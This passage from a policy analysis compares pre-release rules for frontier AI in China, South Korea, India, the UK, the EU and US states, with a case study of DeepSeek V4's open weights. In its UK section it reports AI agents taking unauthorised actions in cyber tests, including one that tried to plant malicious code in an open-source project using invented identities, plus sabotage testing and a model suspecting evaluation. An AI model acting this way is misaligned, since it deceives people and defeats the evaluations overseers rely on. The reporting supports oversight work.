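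The definition of a provider includes those who supply a service through a programming interface, so selling access through an API does not by itself exempt a company from the rules. If other companies use that API in apps for Chinese consumers, the model reaches the public through them. The definition applies less clearly to uploading weights to a repository, because the developer publishes a file and someone else may run the service.

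The Interim Measures also apply to services supplied from abroad to people in mainland China, and the CAC can have a service blocked if it does not comply. Many of the best-known American chatbots are not officially available there.

The exemption is sensible if the regulator is worried about what the public reads, but less so if it is worried about what a model can do, because a developer's most capable model is usually one it has not released yet. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model. A Chinese developer would not have had to file it, and the filing rules have no equivalent of California's confidential summaries on internal use.

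### What the filing achieves and what it costs

Scholars disagree about how strict these rules are. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that they are more lenient than they appear. In her view, Chinese AI legislation signals support for the industry and gives the public little protection. That may help Chinese companies in the short term, but regulators could fall behind and fail to prevent serious accidents.

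The growth of the register supports part of her argument. An authority that wanted to hold the industry back would be unlikely to have let 446 services through in a year or offered applicants personal guidance. But the count of successful filings leaves out companies that gave up and features that companies removed to be safe. The procedure is also strict about political speech, even if it is lenient about other things.

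*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, points out that each new rule adds to officials' experience and leaves them with tools they can reuse, such as the algorithm register. By now, CAC staff have handled hundreds of applications and seen test results from nearly every major Chinese developer. If the Chinese government decided to test models for weapons or loss-of-control risks, it could add the tests to an existing procedure, run by officials who are used to delaying launches.

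Filing is harder for small companies than for large ones. A large company can employ people to write thousands of questions, update keywords every week and monitor the service after launch. For a start-up with ten employees, the same work could delay its first product by months. App registration spares many small companies this work but makes them dependent on the larger companies whose models have been filed. Developers must also train their chatbots to discuss Chinese history and politics within official limits, and the register doesn't show users how that training changed the answers.

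### The export draft of October 2026

The filing rules cover services for people in mainland China, but the government has also proposed controls on exporting AI technology. On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 are in AI, including technologies for large models, agents and computing clusters.

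The draft would ban companies from exporting prohibited technologies and require a licence to export restricted ones. The prohibited list includes using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and the restricted list includes using it to help find software vulnerabilities. The draft would also prohibit exporting models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive legal category of data, and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", whatever their size.

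Unlike the filing rules, the draft uses thresholds for size and capability. According to Rong (2026), in *No Escape Now, China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, a model's core technology would be restricted if the model met any one of these conditions:

- at least 10^26 operations of training compute
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the global top ten for capability

The compute threshold is the same as in California, New York and Illinois. The other two conditions would cover some models that fall below it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is below the parameter limit, but Rong counts it among the top ten. A ranking is an unusual basis for a legal duty because a company can become subject to the duty when a competitor's model gets worse reviews, and be exempt again a month later, without having changed anything.

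One separate threshold for agents covers planning technology that can break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps and complete at least 90 percent of them. Another covers systems in which 60 or more agents work together. No American or European release rule sets thresholds like these.

#### What counts as an export

The draft does not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or an academic paper. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, but Rong expects no practical restriction on their open versions. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also above the limit, and the exemption does not apply to it because Baidu has kept it closed.

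The draft offers an automatic licence for technology that is about to become open source. According to Xie and Huang (2026), in *Commerce Ministry Explains the Revised Export Catalogue*, a ministry spokesperson said companies would basically be able to report an export and carry it out at once. The automatic licence would also apply when a Chinese company runs a restricted model in its own cloud abroad. Installing the model on a foreign customer's servers would need an ordinary licence. Letting foreigners use it through an API, a website or an app would not count as exporting the technology.

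An automatic licence would delay a release very little. Unlike the filing rules, it would ensure that the government heard about an important set of weights before the rest of the world could download them.

#### Registration in the meantime

The ministries have required registration since October 16, before finalizing the catalogue. A company must register before it exports any technology in the draft or completes an export already under way on that date. The duty applies when it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control.

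The third case follows a dispute over Manus, a Chinese-developed AI agent. Its company moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to a takeover by Meta for at least $2 billion. China prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it would stay independent.

Exporters must fill in a registration form with basic information about themselves and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. This form suits a contract between two companies better than an open-weight release, which has no particular recipient and usually no price. The ministry's list of required information does not include safety tests, so officials learn even less about a model's dangers from an export registration than from the CAC's assessment.

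DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the process within a week. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV announced that they had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Cailian Press's *DeepSeek and MiniMax Complete Registration to Take AI Models Abroad* (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covers some recent models and some unreleased ones. Developers can therefore apparently register a model before releasing it.

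The October 16 announcement describes a registration, with no stated requirement that officials agree. But the CCTV-linked account wrote that the companies had obtained rights, and AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) called the result state approval. The CAC's filing is ambiguous in the same way, and companies have reason to treat both the registration and the filing as permission.

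Some in the industry welcomed the new procedure anyway. The founder of a start-up that sells to foreign businesses told Cailian Press that smaller companies had been cautious abroad because they had to guess where the limits were. The ministries invited comments until November 15, and they may still change the thresholds before the catalogue takes effect.

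## South Korea, India and the United Kingdom

South Korea, India and the United Kingdom ask for much less before a release than China does. South Korea makes developers of the most powerful models send the results of their safety work to a government minister. In 2024 India told platforms to get permission before offering unreliable models, then dropped the demand two weeks later. The United Kingdom imposes no legal duty, but a government institute tests some of the most capable models early if their developers agree.

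### South Korea: safety results for the minister

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, regulates "high-impact" AI, transparency for generative AI, and the safety of "high-performance" AI, the Korean term closest to a frontier model (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). Whether a system is high-impact depends on how people use it, so even a small model can qualify. The law lists fields such as medical devices, hiring and lending (CSET translation, 2025, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*). Only the safety duty, in Article 32, is aimed at the most powerful models.

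South Korea may be the first country to have that duty, which officials described as a world first. But the EU had applied similar duties since August 2025, and California's law had taken effect three weeks before South Korea's.

Under the Act's enforcement decree, the safety duty applies only to AI that meets three conditions at once, according to ZDNet Korea's report of November 14, 2026:

- at least 10^26 operations of cumulative training compute
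- use of the most advanced AI technology
- a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights

The compute threshold is almost the same as in California, New York and Illinois, but the other two conditions make the Korean rule narrower. The second condition could also keep the rule up to date without an amendment, by ending the duty for a model that passed 10^26 in 2025 once better models appear and it is no longer state of the art. However, while a developer can calculate its training compute, it has to guess whether the ministry will consider its technology "most advanced" or its risks broad enough.

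It is unclear whether the duty has applied to any model yet. Officials might no longer consider the three models on Epoch AI's list the most advanced, and developers of newer models rarely publish their training compute.

#### What the developer submits, and when

The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life cycle, and set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. It must then submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. Article 32 sets no date for the submission and leaves the method to a ministerial notice. It doesn't require the developer to publish the results, so Korean customers may never see them.

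The ministry was still consulting on the notice in August 2026, seven months after the Act took effect. In *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), BSA, a software trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, urged the ministry to wait. It noted that the ministry had set up a working group in March to improve the Act, and it expected the group to consider whether compute is still a suitable criterion and who should bear the duty. Companies might therefore prepare documents for rules that the ministry was about to change. The complaint is reasonable, but waiting would leave the country's main frontier safety duty without detailed rules for longer.

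The draft notice could also make a company responsible for a model it did not originally train, because a company that brings a model within the rules through a "substantial modification" takes on all the duties. All training-related computing counts towards the total, including fine-tuning and data preparation, although a company may exclude work that made no "substantial contribution" to the model's abilities. BSA complains that the draft defines neither phrase.

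Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a second company adds 1.1 × 10^25, for a total of 1.01 × 10^26. If the change counts as substantial and the model meets the other two conditions, the second company must assess risks from the whole life cycle, including the original training. The first company has no duties under Article 32 because its own version stayed below the threshold. In the EU, the second company would normally not become the model's provider unless it added more than a third of the original compute, which here is 3 × 10^25 operations.

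BSA objects that the second company has usually never seen the original training data or test results. It wants to limit that company's duty to the risks of its own changes. This would be fairer, but then nobody would be responsible under Article 32 for risks from the first 9 × 10^25 operations.

The Act does not require developers to get the minister's consent before releasing a model. The English contents list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) includes articles on an AI safety institute, support for certification and government investigations, but none on registering or approving models. The US International Trade Administration, in *South Korea AI Basic Act*, advises American companies to assess their compliance before launch. This is sensible because the safety work has to begin during development, but it doesn't mean that developers must give the minister the results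 by launch day.

#### Foreign developers and fines

The Act applies to foreign companies whose conduct affects the Korean market, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. Larger foreign companies without an office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative to submit their safety results and deal with the ministry. A company needs a representative if it meets any of several tests, including worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in the previous year or an average of one million daily users in Korea. OpenAI and Google are among the developers affected, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. In comments of December 2025, BSA objected to the use of global revenue, which can bring in a large company with little business in Korea.

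According to the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, the minister can investigate suspected failures to assess risks or submit results. Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act* adds that the minister can order a company to correct or suspend the violation, and that ignoring the order carries a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), a fiftieth of California's maximum for one violation. The fine would be trivial for a large developer, but an order to suspend a popular service in Korea could cost it far more.

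Even these fines are on hold. The Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least one year when it published its draft decree in November 2025 (*Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*). Some companies wanted more relief, but Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reports that the ministry refused to suspend the duties themselves. Developers have therefore had to comply since January 2026, but the grace period for fines cannot end before January 22, 2027.

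A developer covered by Article 32 must give the minister the results of its safety work, but the Act does not require this before release.

### India: a permission rule that lasted two weeks

In early 2024 a journalist asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and its answer angered the government. On March 1, a few weeks before national elections, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent platforms an advisory about AI.

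Platforms could make "under-testing / unreliable" AI models available to Indian users only with the "explicit permission of the Government of India", according to the text quoted in LatestLY's *Seek Nod Before Launching AI Models in India*. They also had to label the output as possibly wrong. Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) lists further demands, including metadata that would make generated content traceable and a pop-up to warn users about errors. The ministry wanted each platform to report within 15 days on what it had done.

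Taken literally, the permission rule covered every chatbot in the country, because all language models make mistakes and are therefore to some extent unreliable. The advisory did not define "under-testing" or specify whether a company needed new permission after each update, or whether it had to suspend services already in use while it waited for permission.

#### A weak legal basis

The ministry based the advisory on the Information Technology Act of 2000 and rules made under it in 2021. These require "intermediaries", companies that carry users' content, such as social networks, to take reasonable care over unlawful material. A company that doesn't can lose its protection from liability for what users post. JSA's *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) notes that the advisory also built on a December 2023 advisory about deepfakes.

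Those laws give the government some power over harmful content, but they don't set up a licensing scheme for AI models. An advisory can remind companies of existing duties but can't create a new duty to seek permission, so a company that refused would have had a strong argument in court. But few large platforms would have wanted to test that argument, because they risked losing their legal protection and their good relations with the government.

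The advisory also did not make clear who had to comply. A start-up that offers its own chatbot publishes the model's answers rather than its users' posts, so it may not be an intermediary. Three days after the advisory, the junior minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar wrote on social media that only large platforms needed permission and start-ups were exempt, but the advisory's text made no such distinction.

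#### Reaction and replacement

Mondaq's *Navigating MeitY's Advisory on Deployment of AI Models* reports that start-ups called the advisory backward-looking and feared it would hold back Indian AI. Their concern was understandable even after Chandrasekhar's promise, because a small company could not safely plan a product around a minister's social media post.

On March 15 the ministry issued a new advisory because the first was ambiguous, according to JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024). The new advisory dropped the permission requirement and the 15-day report but kept the labels. Mondaq's article instead reports that the permission requirement still applies to eight large platforms. The ministry reportedly addressed the revised advisory to those eight, which may explain the confusion, but the new wording calls only for a label before an unreliable model reaches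 users.

In *India's Nimble AI Approach*, Nachiappan (2024) treats the withdrawal as a sign of the government's agility. Withdrawing the rule was better than defending it, but most of its problems were visible in the text from the first day, and a short consultation would probably have found them.

#### Why it failed

A comparison with China helps explain what went wrong in India. China also keeps chatbots off the market until officials are satisfied, and its procedure also grew out of worries about political content. But a Chinese applicant knows which office to approach, which documents to attach and roughly what score its model needs. India required permission without providing an application form, a test, a deadline or an appeals procedure, so even a company eager to comply could not have known what to submit.

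The advisory was also poorly suited to the problem that prompted it, a single answer Gemini gave about Modi in reply to a political question. Officials reviewing the model in advance probably would not have found that exact answer. Labels warn users about such answers with less effort than a review, but do not prevent them.

India's experience is weak evidence against permission rules in general, because the ministry withdrew its rule before building any system for deciding applications. It does show that a government needs legal authority, staff and a clear definition of the models covered before it announces such a rule.

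The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the ministry published in November 2025, are voluntary. They conclude that India doesn't need a separate AI law for now and should rely on existing laws, such as those on data protection and consumer rights. One of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". They encourage companies to publish transparency reports on the risks of their systems and to give users a way to complain, but they impose no penalty on a company that does neither.

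Under the revised advisory and the guidelines, a developer has to hand over nothing to the Indian government before release.

### The United Kingdom: early access by agreement

The United Kingdom has no law requiring a developer to publish a report, register a model or submit it for testing before release. It relies on the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. AISI tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers, much as CAISI does in the United States. The public knows the terms of these agreements mainly through voluntary disclosures by the developers and AISI.

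#### What access AISI gets

The access can be extensive. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic reported in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, as well as non-public configurations and internal security information. The configurations ranged from fully guarded to unprotected, so testers could compare them to separate what the model can do from what its safeguards prevent.

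Testers also worked with data from the classifiers that block dangerous requests. A tester who can see the classifier's score learns how close a failed attempt came and can improve the next one, while an ordinary attacker learns only whether a request got through. Anthropic used the findings to change its defences. If AISI had tested the model only after launch, customers would have used a version with weaker defences until those changes were made.

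The AI Security Institute (AISI) also studies models that developers use inside their own companies. It simulates safety research tasks to see whether a model helping with the research would sabotage it. Such sabotage could make later models less safe in ways that are hard to detect. AISI worked with Anthropic to run these tests on pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. A snapshot is a version saved at one point in development, so the results may not hold exactly for the model that customers get.

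#### What it publishes

AISI publishes many of its methods and results, which makes it more useful to outsiders than the secret American framework. Its cybersecurity results include estimates of how fast models are improving, measured by the length of task a model can complete with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports. The revision raised the implied growth over a year from almost threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

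Developers' own system cards often use different tests, so a buyer could not get such a comparison from them. But AISI has no duty to publish a report on each model, or to publish before release, so its results can appear after customers have started using a model.

#### What it cannot compel

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. AISI had no legal power to demand the model. Ticong reports that people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times the decision caused concern in AISI and elsewhere in the government. The Cabinet Office replied only that AISI continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic.

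AISI had a particular reason to want access because it had recently reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs. The previous model, Mythos 5, was involved in 17 of them. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but a human rejected the code. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the developer's cyber safeguards, so the test did not resemble normal commercial use. Investigators found no real-world harm.

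In its own later assessment, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 percent with Mythos 5. The company cautioned that these figures do not predict real-world behaviour. The improvement may well be genuine, but AISI was well placed to check this kind of result before launch.

Anthropic's reasons for refusing are uncertain. It had paused some outside cyber evaluations after the incident, which might partly explain the decision. Mythos 5.1 was available only to selected American organisations, but AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5, which had the same restriction. It is still unclear whether the unpublished US framework restricts sharing models with foreign governments.

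The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and described the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This weakens any reassuring result, because a model may behave better when it suspects a test than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic had released the model on November 9, weeks before AISI's article appeared.

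#### Agreements or a statute?

Britain's voluntary system has given it earlier access to models than the EU has obtained with its legal powers. AISI was testing unreleased models in 2024, two years before the EU could enforce its rules. ENISA tested Mythos 5 only after its release. Developers may also be more willing to share security details with a partner that cannot fine them.

Because testing is voluntary, a developer can refuse or withdraw access when it expects an embarrassing result, which is when a test matters most. A statute could prevent this by making access a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain. The statute would still have to leave the details of testing to AISI, since useful tests change too quickly for Parliament to specify them. American developers might respond by releasing models later in Britain.

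In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its legislative plans, the UK government promised to seek suitable requirements for developers of the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a bill would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. The government has repeatedly delayed the bill, and more than two years after the speech, AISI still needs developers' consent to test their models.

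A developer has to hand over nothing to the British government before release unless it has agreed to do so.

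## An open-weight release followed through each set of rules

DeepSeek published the weights of its V4 models on April 24, 2026, along with enough figures to estimate how much computing it used to train them. On the simplest estimate, the larger model, V4-Pro, falls just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It is far below the thresholds in California, New York and Illinois. Releasing it therefore triggered only a few duties, most of them about training data.

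### How much computing V4-Pro took

According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion of them on each token. The company trained it on 33 trillion tokens.

C = 6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 3 percent below 10^25. With the 30 percent error that the European Commission allows, the true figure could be from 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25. The smaller V4-Flash, at about 2.5 × 10^24, is clearly below the threshold.

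The estimate for V4-Pro is probably too low, because it leaves out all the training DeepSeek did after pre-training. The company trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. If this later training used at least 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 3 percent of the pre-training total, V4-Pro reached the threshold.

The specialists' training probably counts toward V4-Pro's total, so V4-Pro may well have exceeded the threshold. DeepSeek might argue that the specialists were separate models, since a developer need not count the computing used to train a model whose outputs the new model learns from. But the European Commission also treats a provider's later work on a pre-trained model as work on that same model, and the specialists all started from V4's own base.

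### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of the ordinary duties, but only if they do not pose systemic risk, so a developer of open weights also loses this exemption when its model crosses the 10^25 threshold.

| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | No | Yes |
| Information for downstream providers | No | Yes |
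| Authorised representative, if the developer is outside the EU | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes |
| Notification, risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | Yes |

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It may require users to credit the developer or to share their own versions on the same terms, and it may include proportionate safety restrictions. The developer may verify users' identities if the checks do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country.

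The European Commission lists several restrictions that disqualify a licence:

- use for research or non-commercial purposes only
- a ban on redistributing the model
- an extra licence once a product has more than a certain number of users
- a separate commercial licence for particular uses

The developer also must not make money from access to the model. It can sell optional support, but it loses the exemption if users have to buy that support to get the model. It also loses the exemption if the model can be used only through the developer's own website and that website charges a fee or shows advertisements. Requiring personal data in return for access also counts as payment, unless the developer needs the data strictly for security.

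V4 appears to meet these conditions. DeepSeek released it under the MIT License, a standard licence that allows almost any use. The company also sells access through an API, but anyone can download the same weights for free.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July, probably does not qualify because its licence restricts some commercial use. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a clause covering companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* interprets the clause as an attempt to recover some of the cost of training. If K3 does not qualify, Moonshot owes the AI Office and downstream providers the documents that DeepSeek can skip.

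K3 may also pose systemic risk in the legal sense. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 104 billion active parameters, so the model would pass 10^25 after about 16 trillion training tokens, half of V4-Pro's total. The card does not give K3's token count.

#### Why the exemption stops where it does

The Act grants the exemption because open models help research and the economy, and because publishing the weights and architecture already provides much of the transparency that the documents are for. Neither reason covers training data. Nobody can work out a list of training sources from the weights, so the copyright policy and the public summary remain compulsory.

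The second reason also fails for dangerous capabilities. Once the weights are published, others can look for a dangerous capability, but anyone can also exploit it, so the developer has to look for it before release. It therefore makes sense that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

CSIS's *DeepSeek* article, written about the earlier R1 model, predicted that one of the AI Office's first key decisions under the Act would be whether the systemic-risk rules apply to such models. Training R1's base model, V3, took about a third of the threshold compute, but it is now a close call whether the rules apply to V4-Pro.

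If DeepSeek did cross the threshold, it could use its own technical report to try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, since the report places V4-Pro about three to six months behind the best models in reasoning. The European Commission would also consider how far the model exceeded 10^25, and the margin would be small. But DeepSeek could not rely on its safeguards, because the Commission does not accept them as grounds for rebuttal.

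The answer may also have changed since April. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* page describes an official version from August that replaced the preview. Any further training DeepSeek did for that version counts toward the same total, so a developer just below the threshold has to keep counting for as long as it works on the model.

### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek (2026) published an eight-page model card, titled "Technical Documentation", that covers V4's architecture, size, licence and intended uses. This is more than the exemption requires, but the card has no figures for training compute or energy use and no safety test results. The technical report gives the token count, many benchmark scores and results from tests of Chinese writing, search, office work and coding, but it has no section on safety.

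The card lists a publication date of April 27, three days after the release, but an "updated" date of April 24, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek had it online in time.

Two of the eight pages concern data. DeepSeek used public information from the internet and datasets licensed from other companies, and it tried to filter out personal information. For later training, its researchers prepared questions and answers, a small portion of which may have been based on what users had typed. The card does not name any websites or datasets. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* similarly found that DeepSeek did not make clear which of V3's data it had crawled itself and which came from existing datasets.

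The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades the training-data summaries that developers publish under the EU's AI Act. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method. The lab gives DeepSeek-V4 a D+ for both transparency and usefulness in its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*. Of the 64 entries graded so far, only those for Midjourney and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lower on transparency.

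| Open-weight model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines, US | C+ | C+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral, France | C | C |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek, China | D+ | D+ |
| GPT-OSS | OpenAI, US | None found | None found |

The most telling comparison is Apertus, which Swiss public research institutions built. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That works out to about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly two-thirds of V4-Pro's pre-training total, so a developer can train a model of this scale without being vague about its data.

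Nationality only partly explains the differences between developers. The Chinese developer MiniMax scored C+ and C for its M3 model, above several American companies. The AI Accountability Lab found no summary for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, although OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice.

### The same weights in the United States and China

California's SB 53 did not require DeepSeek to publish a transparency report for V4-Pro because the model's training compute was below the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. DeepSeek would have had to train the model on about 340 trillion tokens, ten times as many as it used, to reach that threshold. New York and Illinois use the same threshold, so a similar release in 2027 would not require a filing in either state.

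DeepSeek may stay below that threshold for some time. Its pre-training compute roughly tripled between V3 in December 2024 and V4 in April 2026. At that pace, it would reach 10^26 operations in early 2029, four years after Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates was the first model to reach that level. DeepSeek's newer models also need less compute for similar performance. The base version of its September model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), performs about as well as the base version of V4-Pro with far fewer active parameters.

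California's training-data law, AB 2013, has no compute threshold and probably applies to V4, because Californians can download it. The data pages in the model card cover some of the topics on the law's list, but in terms about as general as a "high-level summary" can be. California might find it hard to enforce the law against a company in Hangzhou.

According to Dahlkamp and colleagues, the federal testing framework is voluntary and reportedly exempts open-weight models. Interconnected notes that Washington has also debated ways to block or discourage the use of Chinese weights. Such a measure would restrict American users but would not by itself produce any information about the model.

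In China, DeepSeek's duty depends on what it does with the weights. It must file a chatbot before opening it to the mainland public, but the filing rules apply much less clearly to weights posted for download. Another company that downloads V4 and runs its own public chatbot in China becomes the provider of that service and must deal with the authorities itself. Export registration was introduced in October, six months after V4's weights went online.

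| Jurisdiction | Duties triggered by V4-Pro | What DeepSeek published or filed |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Copyright policy and training-data summary, and many more above 10^25 FLOP | Model card and a summary with a grade of D+ |
| California | None under SB 53, probably data documentation under AB 2013 | Two pages on data in the model card |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | None | Nothing required |
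| US federal government | None | Nothing required |
| China, weights for download | Unclear under the filing rules | Model card and technical report |
| China, public chatbot | Security assessment and filing | Any assessment stays with DeepSeek and the regulator |

### When another company changes or hosts the model

Other companies can modify an open-weight model after its release. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), for example, describes further training of the V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips that changed every parameter. In the EU, who is responsible for a modified model still depends on whether the company modifying it uses more than a third of the original training compute, regardless of how many parameters it changes. For V4-Pro, that threshold is about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, equivalent to fine-tuning on 11 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 100 billion tokens would use 0.3 percent of the original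 compute.

The rule leaves a gap for models just under the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. Suppose DeepSeek trains a model with 9.7 × 10^24 operations and a customer adds 4 × 10^23, which takes the total over the threshold. The customer has added only 4 percent, so it would not normally become the provider, and DeepSeek did not do the extra training. Apparently nobody would have to notify the Commission.

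A company that crosses the one-third threshold must document its changes, adopt a copyright policy for its new training data, and publish a summary of that data. If it is based outside the EU, it also needs a representative there. If the original model posed systemic risk, the company takes on all the extra duties for such models, because the European Commission assumes that the original developer could not have foreseen the effects of such a large change.

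If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 if that model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it does not. Kimi K3's model card does not give its token count. A company could fine-tune K3 on about 5.3 trillion tokens before reaching the higher threshold, but only about 53 billion before reaching the lower one. If Moonshot does not reveal enough to settle which threshold applies, its customers cannot be sure how much fine-tuning they can do before reaching it.

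Hosting a model without changing it carries much lighter duties. NVIDIA offers V4-Pro on a trial service under its own terms and states on its page that it neither owns nor developed the model. Under the EU's AI Act, DeepSeek remains the provider. Willison counted seven companies offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day Moonshot published the weights, and none of them would become its provider just by running it.

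A company that builds V4 into a product, such as a tool for sorting job applications, is responsible for that product under the Act's separate rules for AI systems. It has to understand the model well enough to meet its own duties, but the open-source exemption means DeepSeek doesn't have to give it the integration documents that a closed developer would have to provide. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, which may help when a developer withholds documents it must provide.

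### Why open weights strain these rules

Most of the rules are written as if developers control their models after release. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) argues that the EU's AI Act is designed around a largely linear chain from model to product to user, whereas developers now build on one another's models and combine several in one product. Open weights make that chain harder to trace.

If the Commission ordered DeepSeek to withdraw V4-Pro, the company could shut down its API in Europe and delete its files from the download site. But the MIT License lets people who already have the weights keep them and pass them on, and the Commission would have to pursue the hosts and users one by one.

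Users can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model until it stops refusing, and downloaded weights come without the classifiers that guard a closed model. A risk assessment that tests only the model as released therefore misses the version a determined attacker would use.

Copies can also lose their labels. *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators worry companies may be unknowingly relying on Chinese AI through "open-source" software built on it. A buyer who does not know which model is inside a product cannot look up the model developer's documents.

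The developer may also have no office in the country. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) describes an unprecedented wave of scrutiny from data-protection authorities and others after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Authorities can block an app or question the company behind it, but neither step affects copies that run on someone else's computers. The EU's exemption makes this worse by excusing foreign open-source developers from appointing a representative. The AI Office may therefore have nobody in the Union to ask about a model whose copies it cannot recall.

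K3's size makes its use somewhat easier to regulate. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so few people can run the full model at home, and most will use a hosting company. Regulators could approach those hosts, as they already do with other online services, but the release rules impose almost no requirements on them. This advantage will shrink as smaller models catch up in capability.

### The case for asking less

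Defenders of open weights can answer that publishing the weights is a strong form of disclosure. Nobody needs DeepSeek's consent to test V4, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute needed Anthropic's consent to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Testers can also remove V4's safeguards to see what the model can do without them.

Kimi K3 shows how useful independent testing can be. Moonshot's own figures put it close to the leading American models on many benchmarks, but an independent British test found that its hacking skills lag far behind theirs, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that in a long simulated attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models finished it six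 or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the most the models could do, so ordinary customers would get less from the closed ones.

This argument holds for the model's capabilities but not for its history. A tester can measure how well V4 writes malicious code, but cannot learn from the weights which books DeepSeek copied, whether it tested for weapons risks or what it decided to ignore.

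Defenders also argue that paperwork is hardest for small developers. A university team or start-up has no compliance department and may keep its weights private if publishing them brings legal duties. The EU has largely met this objection, because its exemption removes the longest documents and few academic groups could afford to train a model with 10^25 operations.

The training-data summary, which every developer must still provide, does not seem to overwhelm small ones. Pleias, a small French company, has the highest grades on the Dublin list, and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 scored a B+ for both transparency and usefulness. These developers care about openness more than most, so their results do not prove that the work is easy, but they make it hard for DeepSeek to claim it lacks the resources.

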